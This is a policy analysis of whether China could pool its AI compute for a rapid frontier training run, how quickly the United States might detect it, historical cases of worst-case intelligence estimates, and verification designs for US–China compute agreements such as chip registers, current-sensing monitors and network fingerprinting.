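These are the earliest times anyone could see anything. Cleared land can reveal a planned building long before it opens, but it gives almost no warning of pooling because the tenant and the chips may remain unknown until the opening. Rents react quickly, but analysts would need time to rule out an ordinary shortage. If they took 30 days to become confident and officials took another 30 to decide, only about 40 days of the run would remain.

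A larger pool would leave even less time. Taking half the chips in China would be far more conspicuous than taking 16%, but it would shorten the same run from 100 days to 32. The 60 days of analysis and deliberation would then end four weeks after the training did. Beijing might not use the extra chips that way, since a government with that much compute would probably train a larger model.

Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking a country's "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time from a decision to use computing for a national purpose until the capacity is ready. This could be years for a new campus but might be weeks for requisitioned clusters, especially if officials already had a live database of the country's machines. The shorter the latency, the more a rival has to judge China by its potential instead of its current activity.

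The possible responses also take different amounts of time. Export controls can't remove chips already in China, and a new American data center would take a year or more to build. Once a run had begun, Washington could realistically use diplomacy, sabotage it had prepared in advance, or stronger defenses against whatever the model might be able to do. The defenses would still be worthwhile after training ended, because Beijing would need more time to test and deploy the model.

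The length of that time is disputed. Arnold worries about a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days, which no intelligence agency could follow. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have the step from automated AI research to superintelligence taking months to years. If they are right, an agency that missed one training run could still detect the project later, because the project would need many more runs and each would leave new traces.

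Late warnings could also provoke harsher responses. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research by Bas and Coe, who found that a rival's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the existence of its weapons program. If analysts notice a campus two years early, Washington has time to ask questions and negotiate. With convincing evidence of requisition only 40 days before the end of a training run, it would have to choose quickly between sabotage and accepting the result.

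## The worst-case argument in US policy

Some Americans think Washington can't afford to wait for proof of a Chinese crash effort. Put as a chain of reasoning, their case is:

1. Beijing could pool its compute quickly.
2. The United States might not notice in time.
3. Coming second in advanced AI would be disastrous.
4. Washington should therefore act as if pooling were already under way.

Different people have defended different steps, and some of them have also given good reasons for doubt.

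### Could Beijing move quickly?

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued for the first two steps on a 2024 podcast. The host asked what Xi Jinping should do if he were "scale-pilled", meaning convinced that larger training runs produce better AI. Patel answered, "you must now centralize the compute resources". He suggested putting a million Nvidia H20 chips in one data center, and thought China could build a gigawatt site in about six months.

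Both numbers are less alarming than they sound. By ChinaTalk's conversion, a million H20s equal about 150,000 H100e, half of what the 10^27 FLOP run needs. Six months would be very fast, since Horinger's much smaller first building took 20 months.

Patel himself had doubts. He said China was clearly not yet convinced of the value of scaling up AI, and that centralizing might slow research because fewer people could try out their own ideas. The other guest, Jon Y, who runs the YouTube channel Asianometry, worried about a political appointee becoming a "single point of failure". The companies would also have to cooperate after years of domestic competition, which *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes as brutal.

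A newer objection is that frontier developers don't use most of their compute for the main training run. Patel estimated in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (August 2026) that Anthropic's initial training of Mythos used less than 200 MW for about two months, while the company had far more power available. About half of a leading lab's compute goes to research, such as testing new designs and data mixtures. Most leading Chinese labs have only 100 to 200 MW in total, so pooling could help them most with these experiments. The first premise still partly holds, because experiments can run on separate clusters without fast links between them.

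The state has also done some of the preparation. CGTN (2026) reports that a national monitoring and dispatch platform had connected 1.37 million petaflops of AI compute by the end of March, about 73% of the official total.

Even if China pooled all the AI chips inside the country, it might not overtake one American company in computing power. Patel expects Anthropic to have more than 5 GW by the end of 2026. At the H100's 1.3 kW per chip, 5 GW would power about 3.8 million H100e, and newer chips do more per watt. ChinaTalk's central estimate for China's total is less than half that number.

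### Would Washington notice?

Patel said on the 2024 podcast that he didn't think outsiders would notice a giant Chinese data center. He described a gigawatt as a tiny amount of power for China, and suggested that Beijing could convert a 5 GW aluminum plant and build other smelters to replace the lost metal.

He is right about national electricity statistics, but the converted smelter's extra cooling equipment would still be visible from above. The premise is stronger if it concerns what a site is for and who controls it. The US government might watch a campus for two years and learn only in the last month that the Chinese government had taken it over.

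The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes a related argument about late warning in a joint report on Chinese AI models published in November. It compares freely downloadable Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecom equipment, which spread through American networks before Washington paid billions of dollars to remove it. The comparison doesn't quite fit a failure to notice, because the House Intelligence Committee had publicly warned about the two companies in 2012. Carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, so better intelligence would not have solved the problem.

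### How bad would second place be?

*NVIDIA's New Moat & Why China is Semiconductor Pilled* (2026), a transcript of a February podcast with Patel, opens with the claim that China won't become the dominant power if the West wins in AI, but that otherwise "China definitely will rise". On this view, the United States needs AI to avoid a decline that would happen without it, so coming second would be a disaster even if China never misused its models.

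The best objection came from Kyle Chan, who testified to Congress in April 2026 that China is running "several different AI races", not just one to AGI. He said the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything depended on compute and a race to AGI. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes the same case.

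*Two Loops* (2026), published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, makes the related argument that Chinese factories generate valuable data as they adopt AI, and that this could give China an advantage even if export controls limited its training compute. The United States could then fall behind in manufacturing even if an American project reached AGI first.

Defenders of the third premise can reply that Beijing's aims may change, and that a small lead could grow quickly once AI does most AI research. The Institute for Progress finds empirical support for rapid progress toward that kind of automation, but says its effect on the pace of AI progress is less well understood. So far, Chinese models have trailed American ones by several months without a disaster for either country, so the premise depends on the next few years being very different.

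### Acting as if pooling had begun

The best-known proposal for a crash program is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (November 2024), which asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", which requires suppliers to fill the government's orders ahead of others.

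The same chapter found that China was having "mixed success" in AI and that the United States led in models and total compute. It did not report a Chinese AGI project. The recommendation rested mainly on the idea that the first country to master a technology can shift the balance of power, an argument one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, made to Reuters at the time. ThePrint's coverage of the proposal described the commission as known for hawkish ideas.

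Commissioners Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken discussed the plan with Axios (2025) that February. In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to speed up science with AI, using federal data and supercomputers, not to race to AGI.

The commission's recent recommendations are more specific. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on November 18, has a chapter on China's bid to control AI technology "from Wafer to Weights". Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists the report's main AI proposals as security reviews for some uses of Chinese models and a new requirement that chip exporters certify that sales to China don't take manufacturing capacity the United States needs.

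Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* explains how a crash program could provoke the race it is meant to win. They call this a trust dilemma, in which both countries would prefer mutual restraint but each will race if it expects the other to. An American program would give Beijing a reason to expect the US to race. A DX rating and government contracts with rival AI companies would also be public, so Chinese analysts would have unusually good evidence of state command and might well recommend that China pool its own training efforts in response.

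Supporters of a program can answer that Beijing already sees hundreds of billions of dollars of American data centers and may race no matter what Washington does. If so, American restraint would only give China time. The disagreement is largely about how much a formal government project would add to the alarm that private spending already causes.

### How uncertainty becomes a number

In April 2026, *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, a South China Morning Post story republished by The Star, described a possible "dark pool" of machines missing from public records.

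The number behind the headline was public. Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, announced it at a press conference on April 21, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). One EFLOPS, or exaflops, is a billion billion operations per second. The World Internet Conference (2026) gives the same figure and specifies that it is for 16-bit arithmetic.

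The story divided this total by the Chinese computing power on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. A ratio of 6,000 implies a Top500 figure of only about 0.3 exaflops. The two numbers differ in several ways:

- **Precision.** The Top500 uses 64-bit arithmetic, which is much more demanding than the 16-bit arithmetic in the ministry's figure. The story says that converting the ministry's total would reduce it to between 120 and 230 exaflops.
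- **Coverage.** The ministry counts AI computing across the country. The Top500 lists individual supercomputers whose owners choose to submit results, and China has stopped submitting its most advanced machines.
- **Measurement.** Top500 machines have to complete a standard test, while national totals usually add up the speeds that chips can reach in theory.

The first correction alone reduces the ratio from 6,000 to between about 400 and 700. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from comparing a whole country's AI data centers with a short list of supercomputers.

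A more useful comparison is with the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic:

1,882 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.9 million H100s

ChinaTalk's central estimate for the chips inside China is around 1.8 million H100e, so the "dark" compute is about as large as outsiders already thought. Multiplying ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million by 6,000 would instead give China almost 17 billion H100e, more than 800 times the number of AI chips in the world.

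Even careful estimates depend heavily on assumptions. In a separate analysis, ChinaTalk started with the compute that Chinese AI services and training appear to need, at least 558,000 H100e. It then assumed that only 20% of the whole fleet is utilized, because some chips are in reserve, in transit or not yet online, which gives a total fleet of 2.8 million H100e. Assuming 40% utilization would give 1.4 million.

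Officials can also exaggerate without using a false number. They might take the high end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, 1.6 million H100e instead of 660,000, then assume that Beijing could pool nearly all of them and run them efficiently. If each of these three assumptions has a 5% chance of being too low, and they are independent, the chance that all three are too low is 1 in 8,000. A briefing that reports only the final total would not show how unlikely it is.

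### What the missile gap cost

The missile gap began with a similar shift from what a rival could do to what it was expected to do. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capability to field 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The fear had some basis, since the Soviets had tested such a missile the year before, but a working missile didn't show that they had decided to build hundreds.

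American spy planes could photograph only part of the country. The first successful spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, and over the following year satellites covered many of the places where missiles might be. The estimates then fell quickly:

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missile force |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 possible in 1960; 500 possible in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
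| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Later accounts of the true number in 1961 | 4 |

By then Washington had made several decisions that were hard to reverse. In December 1957 NATO agreed to host American intermediate-range missiles, which later went to Britain, Italy and Turkey. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In March 1961, as president, he asked Congress for money to expand the planned missile submarine fleet from 19 to 29 and to double Minuteman production capacity.

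Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February that there was no gap, so the mistake can't explain the whole buildup. The military services and members of Congress had their own reasons to want more missiles. But the false alarm made the buildup much easier to defend. The buildup left the Soviets far behind, which was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. The secret deal that ended the crisis included removing the American missiles from Turkey.

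### A secret program that was real

Worst-case thinking would have been much more accurate about Soviet biological weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them, then greatly expanded its secret program. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, which officially developed vaccines and medicines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible. The West learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can look similar from above. A pooled training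 run inside an ordinary cloud campus would be hard to identify from satellite images for the same reason.

An American official who assumed the worst about the Soviet biological weapons program in 1979 would have been right, but that wouldn't have justified copying it. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and making more anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax. Vaccines, better disease surveillance and recruiting people inside the program were more useful responses.

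The Soviet biological weapons program also drew on worst-case reasoning. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, writes in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were secretly continuing their program. He changed his mind only after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991.

### When to act on the worst case

Whether to act before the evidence arrives depends on the cost of acting, the loss it would prevent and the chance that the threat is real. Suppose that:

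- a crash program costs 10 units, whether or not China is pooling;
- pooling would cause an expected loss of 200 if Washington did nothing, but 100 if it started the program in time;
- better monitoring costs 1, gives timely warning of 80% of real efforts, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time.

The crash program prevents a loss of 100, so it beats waiting once the chance of pooling exceeds 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. The table gives the total expected cost of each policy. All the figures are illustrative.

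| Chance of pooling | Wait | Start the program now | Monitor, and start only after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 10 | 15 | 7.9 |
| 20% | 40 | 30 | 27 |
| 50% | 100 | 60 | 65.3 |

At a 5% chance of pooling, for example, the cost of monitoring is 1 for the monitoring itself, about 0.9 for programs started after true or false alarms, 4 for losses after timely warnings and 2 for losses after missed ones. Monitoring is the best policy at both 5% and 20%. At 50%, Washington should start a program immediately, because even if a search found no sign of pooling, the chance would still be 17%, above the 10% threshold.

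Late warnings can reverse this result. If monitoring gives timely warning of only 20% of real efforts, its total cost at a 20% chance of pooling rises from 27 to 37.8, and starting the program now is better. This is the strongest support for the worst-case argument, and it applies mainly to requisition, the quickest form of pooling.

The risk that a US crash program would provoke China into pooling weakens the case for starting one. If starting the program raised the chance of pooling from 20% to more than 30%, waiting would be better than acting. Someone who finds *The Manhattan Trap* convincing should therefore demand much stronger evidence before supporting a crash program.

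Cheap precautions need far less evidence to justify them. One that cost 0.5 and prevented a loss of 20 would be worthwhile at any probability above 2.5%. Protecting American models from theft might qualify, since it would also help against ordinary spies and criminals.

The Institute for Progress takes this approach in an August 2026 report on automating AI research. It favors policies that would be worth having even if the feared risks turned out to be small. It recommends that intelligence agencies improve their collection and analysis on foreign AI development (recommendation 5) and "develop and operationalize unilateral means of AI compute monitoring" (recommendation 12), meaning methods that don't need Beijing's permission.

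The institute's proposals address what Washington knows least about, though they aren't specifically about pooling. Agencies would learn most from sources who could quickly report when a campus changed hands. If those sources could give timely warning of 80% of real efforts, monitoring would be the cheapest policy in the example at both 5% and 20%, even if it cost almost three times as much.

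## Verification and the design of compute agreements

Outside monitoring can find most large data centers but seldom shows what they are doing. An agreement between the United States and China could let inspectors check. No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted several in enough detail to assess how well each would work if China pooled its compute.

### Three tasks

A limit on AI training works only if somebody controls every group of chips large enough to break it. Koopmanschap and Barten divide that job into three tasks:

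1. Find existing chips that a state has hidden.
2. Track new chips from the factory to a declared site.
3. Check that declared sites do only what the agreement allows.

Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, a state could declare every chip it owned and then use them all for a forbidden training run. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats failure at each task as a separate way for governments to lose the ability to restrain AI.

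Pooling inside declared sites is mainly a problem for the third task. If Beijing turned ten declared campuses over to one training run, inspectors would already know where they were. No chips would have to move, and satellite images would look the same before and after.

An agreement that limits the size of training runs would make it less important to know who ordered a run, because the limit would apply regardless. But inspectors would have to work out which companies' computing counts toward the same run. Suppose the limit is 10^27 FLOP and five companies each report a run of 3 × 10^26. All five runs are legal if the companies are training separate models, but if they are training one model together, the total is 1.5 × 10^27 and the run is illegal. Inspectors who checked each site separately could miss this. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) calls a run spread across firms a problem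 of accounting and attribution, which is different from finding a secret cluster.

### How large a hidden facility could be

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how each verification task changes as the limit falls and smaller clusters become big enough to break it. Checking declared sites still works fairly well, because inspectors can examine chips one by one and, if doubts remain, the operator can cut power to the whole building. Tracking new chips also still works, because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates nearly all advanced AI chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

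The argument about new chips is weaker for China. Huawei is expected to produce about 880,000 H100e in 2026, enough for three simultaneous runs of 10^27 FLOP. Tracking those chips would require inspectors in Chinese factories as well as records from TSMC.

Hidden facilities become much harder to find as they shrink, because their cooling equipment and electricity use look more like those of ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody concealed them, but couldn't rule out concealed ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Both figures are rough. They also don't account for legal and commercial obstacles, or for how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, which could be the hardest part of a deal between the two countries.

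The size of a possible hidden site determines which training limits a monitor could guarantee. At 40% utilization, one H100e performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so:

FLOP a hidden site could complete = its H100e × 3.4 × 10^19 × days before discovery

In a year, a site of 10,000 H100e could complete about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a site of 100,000 could complete 1.2 × 10^27. If sites of 100,000 might exist, monitors couldn't rule out anyone exceeding 10^27 FLOP within a year. Several hidden sites together could do more, and the Plan A team's estimate of what China could divert is higher still.

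### The limits in current drafts

Four drafts set numerical limits: Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, a proposal for a global "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and a draft treaty from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of the MIRI draft. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison and converts computing speeds into H100 equivalents at 16-bit precision.

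| Draft | Bans training runs above | H100e needed for that run in 100 days | Limits on a single site |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | License above about 1,000 H100s; ban above about 100,000 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | License above about 100 H100s; ban above about 10,000 |
| "Pause button" proposal | 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | None specified |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 290 | Monitoring above 16 H100s |

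Satellites would be most useful for enforcing the first two bans on training, because a developer in a hurry would need a very large site to break them. Satellites would be almost useless for finding the 290 H100e that could break MIRI's ban in 100 days. MIRI's draft therefore depends much more on registering chips and on people who know where the chips are.

MIRI sets its limit so low because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute each year. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 annually. At those rates, a model that needs 290,000 H100e today would need only 10,000 in about ten months to three years. A limit that satellites could enforce might therefore soon stop preventing dangerous models. MIRI's draft would also restrict research into more efficient training to slow this process, a restriction that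 would be even harder to verify than a limit on chips.

### Six layers of checks

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. They think a complete version of any one could be enough by itself, so a cheater would have to get past all six. Satellite images are only a supplement in this scheme. The six layers are at very different stages:

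| Group | Layer | What it would do | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Security functions | Record what a chip runs | Basic versions are common; stronger ones need development |
| Attached monitors | Network taps | Capture data that chips exchange | Researchers have a detailed design for one type but haven't built it |
| Attached monitors | Analog sensors | Compare power or current with declared work | A laboratory test on one chip has worked |
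| People | Whistleblower programs | Protect and reward insiders who report cheating | They exist in other fields, such as finance |
| People | Interviews | Question engineers and managers | Nuclear inspectors already do this |
| People | National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | States already do this |

Chip features could eventually give the most precise evidence, but the chips already in data centers lack the most useful ones. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) notes that current chips can't prove their location or require a license that an authority must renew. Engineers can't add these features later unless a chip already has suitable firmware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions good enough to withstand a capable state.

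Attached monitors could work with existing chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports a test in which a probe measured the current supplied to one Nvidia H200. A program learned the current patterns of the chip's declared work, which was answering users or standing idle, and raised an alarm when the current deviated from them. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds. Because the program doesn't need examples of cheating, it can catch disguises nobody has anticipated.

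This result is promising, but the test used one chip and a very small model. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If 290,000 chips each had a monitor with the same error rate, inspectors would get about 33,000 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to combine readings from many chips. The monitor also needs an honest recording of the declared work first. Kimpson found that if the operator trains a model during that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without giving any sign that something is wrong.

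Network taps may be the best way to detect a training run split across several companies' sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device on the links between a data center and the outside world that would calculate a short digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves. The operator would keep the data, and inspectors would get only the fingerprints. Inspectors could later pick records at random and have a secure facility check that the stored data matches the fingerprints and the operator's declared work.

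Random checks can be powerful even when inspectors look at only a tiny fraction of the records. If the operator has misreported a share *p* of them, and inspectors check *k*, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would catch at least one about 96% of the time. Two sites training a trillion-parameter model together might exchange 2 TB of model updates at a time, all of which would have to pass through the monitored links. Inspectors would then have evidence that a ByteDance site and an Alibaba site were working on the same model. But the method assumes that no other cable or radio link leaves the building, and it can't help with a site that inspectors don't know about. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

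The verification layers that rely on people need the least preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private cheaters and much less effective against states. For the next few years, a US–China agreement would probably have to depend on inspectors inside the buildings, with sensors supporting their work.

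### Inside the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement to stop anyone from developing superintelligence until researchers can make it safe. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each would have a veto over the technical body that runs it.

Within 120 days, each country would have to put every cluster above 16 H100 equivalents into a declared, monitored facility. It would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory until they were installed at a declared site.

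Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

At the limit of 16 H100s, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about two years with efficient 8-bit training. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident.

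The original definition of a cluster was based mainly on calculating speed, so a developer could train secretly across many small clusters, each below the limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a second limit of 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A developer would then need about five times as many sites. According to MIRI's article, the change would nearly double the cost of cheating, while Rahman's paper gives an increase of roughly 50% for a 10^25 FLOP run. The extra sites may matter more than the extra money, since each would need technicians to install and maintain the machines, and any of them could reveal the operation.

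This change does little about pooling, since a government that controls large campuses does not need thousands of tiny ones. The rules on declared sites matter more because, under MIRI's draft, a pooled run of 10^27 FLOP would exceed the legal limit a thousandfold, and inspectors would be in the buildings when it began.

### Gathering chips makes them easier to take

Moving chips into a few monitored places also partly pools them. China's smuggled Nvidia chips, for example, seem to be scattered among many small buyers. Under MIRI's draft, Beijing would have to find them and bring them together within 120 days, and keep a list of their serial numbers.

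If the agreement then collapsed, the Chinese government would have most of the country's AI chips in known buildings on its own territory. The 1.8 million H100e inside China could in theory complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 16 days. In practice, connecting the sites and getting different kinds of chips to work together would take longer.

The danger is smaller for the biggest data centers, because Scher and colleagues would leave them where they are, under private ownership, and they would be easy to requisition with or without an agreement. Their draft also allows limits on the speed of connections between chips, so a government that seized the chips might have to install faster network equipment before it could train a large model.

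Expelling the inspectors would also be a clear warning. Washington would know on the first day that something was wrong, whereas without an agreement an analyst might spend weeks deciding whether rising chip rents were a sign of requisition. Gathering the chips could therefore give Washington earlier notice of Beijing's preparations, but it could also shorten those preparations. Whether the earlier notice is worth the lost time depends on what Washington could do in the time left.

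Scher and colleagues argue that chips are "easier to surveil and strike" when gathered together, which they expect to deter cheating. But the threat of a strike, a version of the sabotage strategy, also gives each country a reason to hold some chips back. Scher and colleagues also discuss destroying the chips and the factories that make them, but they prefer to keep the chips and monitor them. After such destruction, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI services.

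### The inspections dispute before the 1963 test ban

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspectors could learn far more than whether a country is cheating. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected country's security. If one side needs more access than the other can safely allow, they can't reach an agreement even if both want one.

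The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with verification when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect explosions in the air or sea, but seismologists couldn't always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. According to Time, Washington proposed 20 inspections in 1960 and Moscow offered three. The next year Moscow withdrew its offer and said the West only wanted to send "NATO spies".

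According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev told Kennedy in December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, that he would accept inspections after all, at two or three a year. The Americans lowered their demand to ten and then seven, but the talks stalled. The Harvard Crimson reported that the US government thought the Soviets could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, although recent progress in seismology had made its demand for inspections harder to justify. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that even Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

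Daley points out that the numbers three and seven reflected how much doubt each government thought it should accept, not a technical calculation. Suppose one of 50 unexplained tremors in a year is a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. If better instruments narrowed the list to ten tremors, the chances would be 30% and 70%. Seven inspections are always better than three, but science couldn't settle what chance of detection was high enough.

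The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. This removed the need for the inspections that worried Moscow, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The two sides reached agreement after only 12 days of talks. The treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the air, but both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

### What inspectors would learn about AI

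AI data centers may be harder to inspect than missile silos, because the same machines do legal and illegal work. Daley lists some of what a monitor might learn while checking a training run: how quickly a country can mobilize its compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how a leading company develops its models. An analyst looking for pooling would especially want to know how quickly China can mobilize its compute. Beijing would have good reason to hide this even without a pooled effort.

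AI can help a monitor find cheating in a small amount of data, but it can also help the monitor extract secrets from the same data. The inspected country may then share less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads to demands for more access. Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy, meaning that inspectors should get an answer about compliance separate from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what they took away. The fingerprinting device is an attempt at this, since the operator could see every fingerprint sent to the inspectors. Daley considers it still uncertain whether such filters could work across a whole agreement.

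Military sites would be the hardest to verify. Barnett warns that states may refuse to include their military data centers, even though rivals would need to know that those sites held no large undeclared clusters. The complex near Beijing would be an obvious target for inspection. MIRI's draft allows less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, but the automated methods still need the most development.

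### Designing an agreement that could expose pooling

Following the example of the test ban, countries could start with limits they can enforce without seeing everything. For AI, they could set a limit on training runs well above what an undiscovered site could complete and require registration of sites above 10,000 H100e. The two countries could lower both thresholds as monitoring improved. Scher and colleagues discuss a similar sequence for gathering chips, starting with sites above 100,000 H100e in the first ten days, followed by those above 10,000 in the next 30. They warn that a slower schedule gives cheaters more time to hide chips. A high limit on training runs also permits many powerful models, so it would suit countries that want warning of a very large effort better than those that want to stop AI development.

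Daley considers an agreement meant mainly to give warning. The United States and China could train models as large as they liked, but each would have to declare any run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to join. If neither could count on a permanent lead, both might value the warning more than secrecy.

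The first declaration would have to be accurate, because inspectors would compare everything later with it. Owners of smuggled chips in China would have to admit to holding them, and unless Washington promised not to punish those owners, the declaration might omit a third of China's compute. Inspectors would also have to be present when technicians recorded the normal behavior of declared chips, to avoid the corrupted baselines that Kimpson found so damaging.

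To expose pooling, the register should list each site's main users as well as its owner and number of chips. Advance notice of large chip transfers would reveal a new pooled campus, since filling one would take hundreds of thousands of chips. But Beijing could requisition existing clusters without moving any chips, so the agreement should also require notice when a large block of compute passes from one user to another. If Beijing took over five companies' clusters without giving notice, that would itself be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to prove what the government planned to train.

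Challenge inspections, which one side can demand at short notice, would test whether these records were true. Rahman cites a precedent from nuclear arms control: under an arrangement that began in 2011, the United States and Russia carried out 18 short-notice inspections a year at each other's nuclear facilities, far more than the number that blocked the 1963 deal. MIRI's draft suggests giving inspectors access to any registered cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Arguments between governments over access would matter more than travel time, because a 100-day run could finish during a long dispute. The agreement should set a deadline for entry and specify the consequences of refusal.

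Inspectors would still need to know where to look, and insiders could tell them. The US program for reporting financial fraud pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. Rahman reports that the Senate has passed a bill to create a similar program for illegal chip exports. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project would need much stronger protection than American law could provide in China, so Scher and colleagues suggest offering asylum as well as money. A confidential channel to the inspectors at declared sites would also help, because engineers could use it without leaving China.
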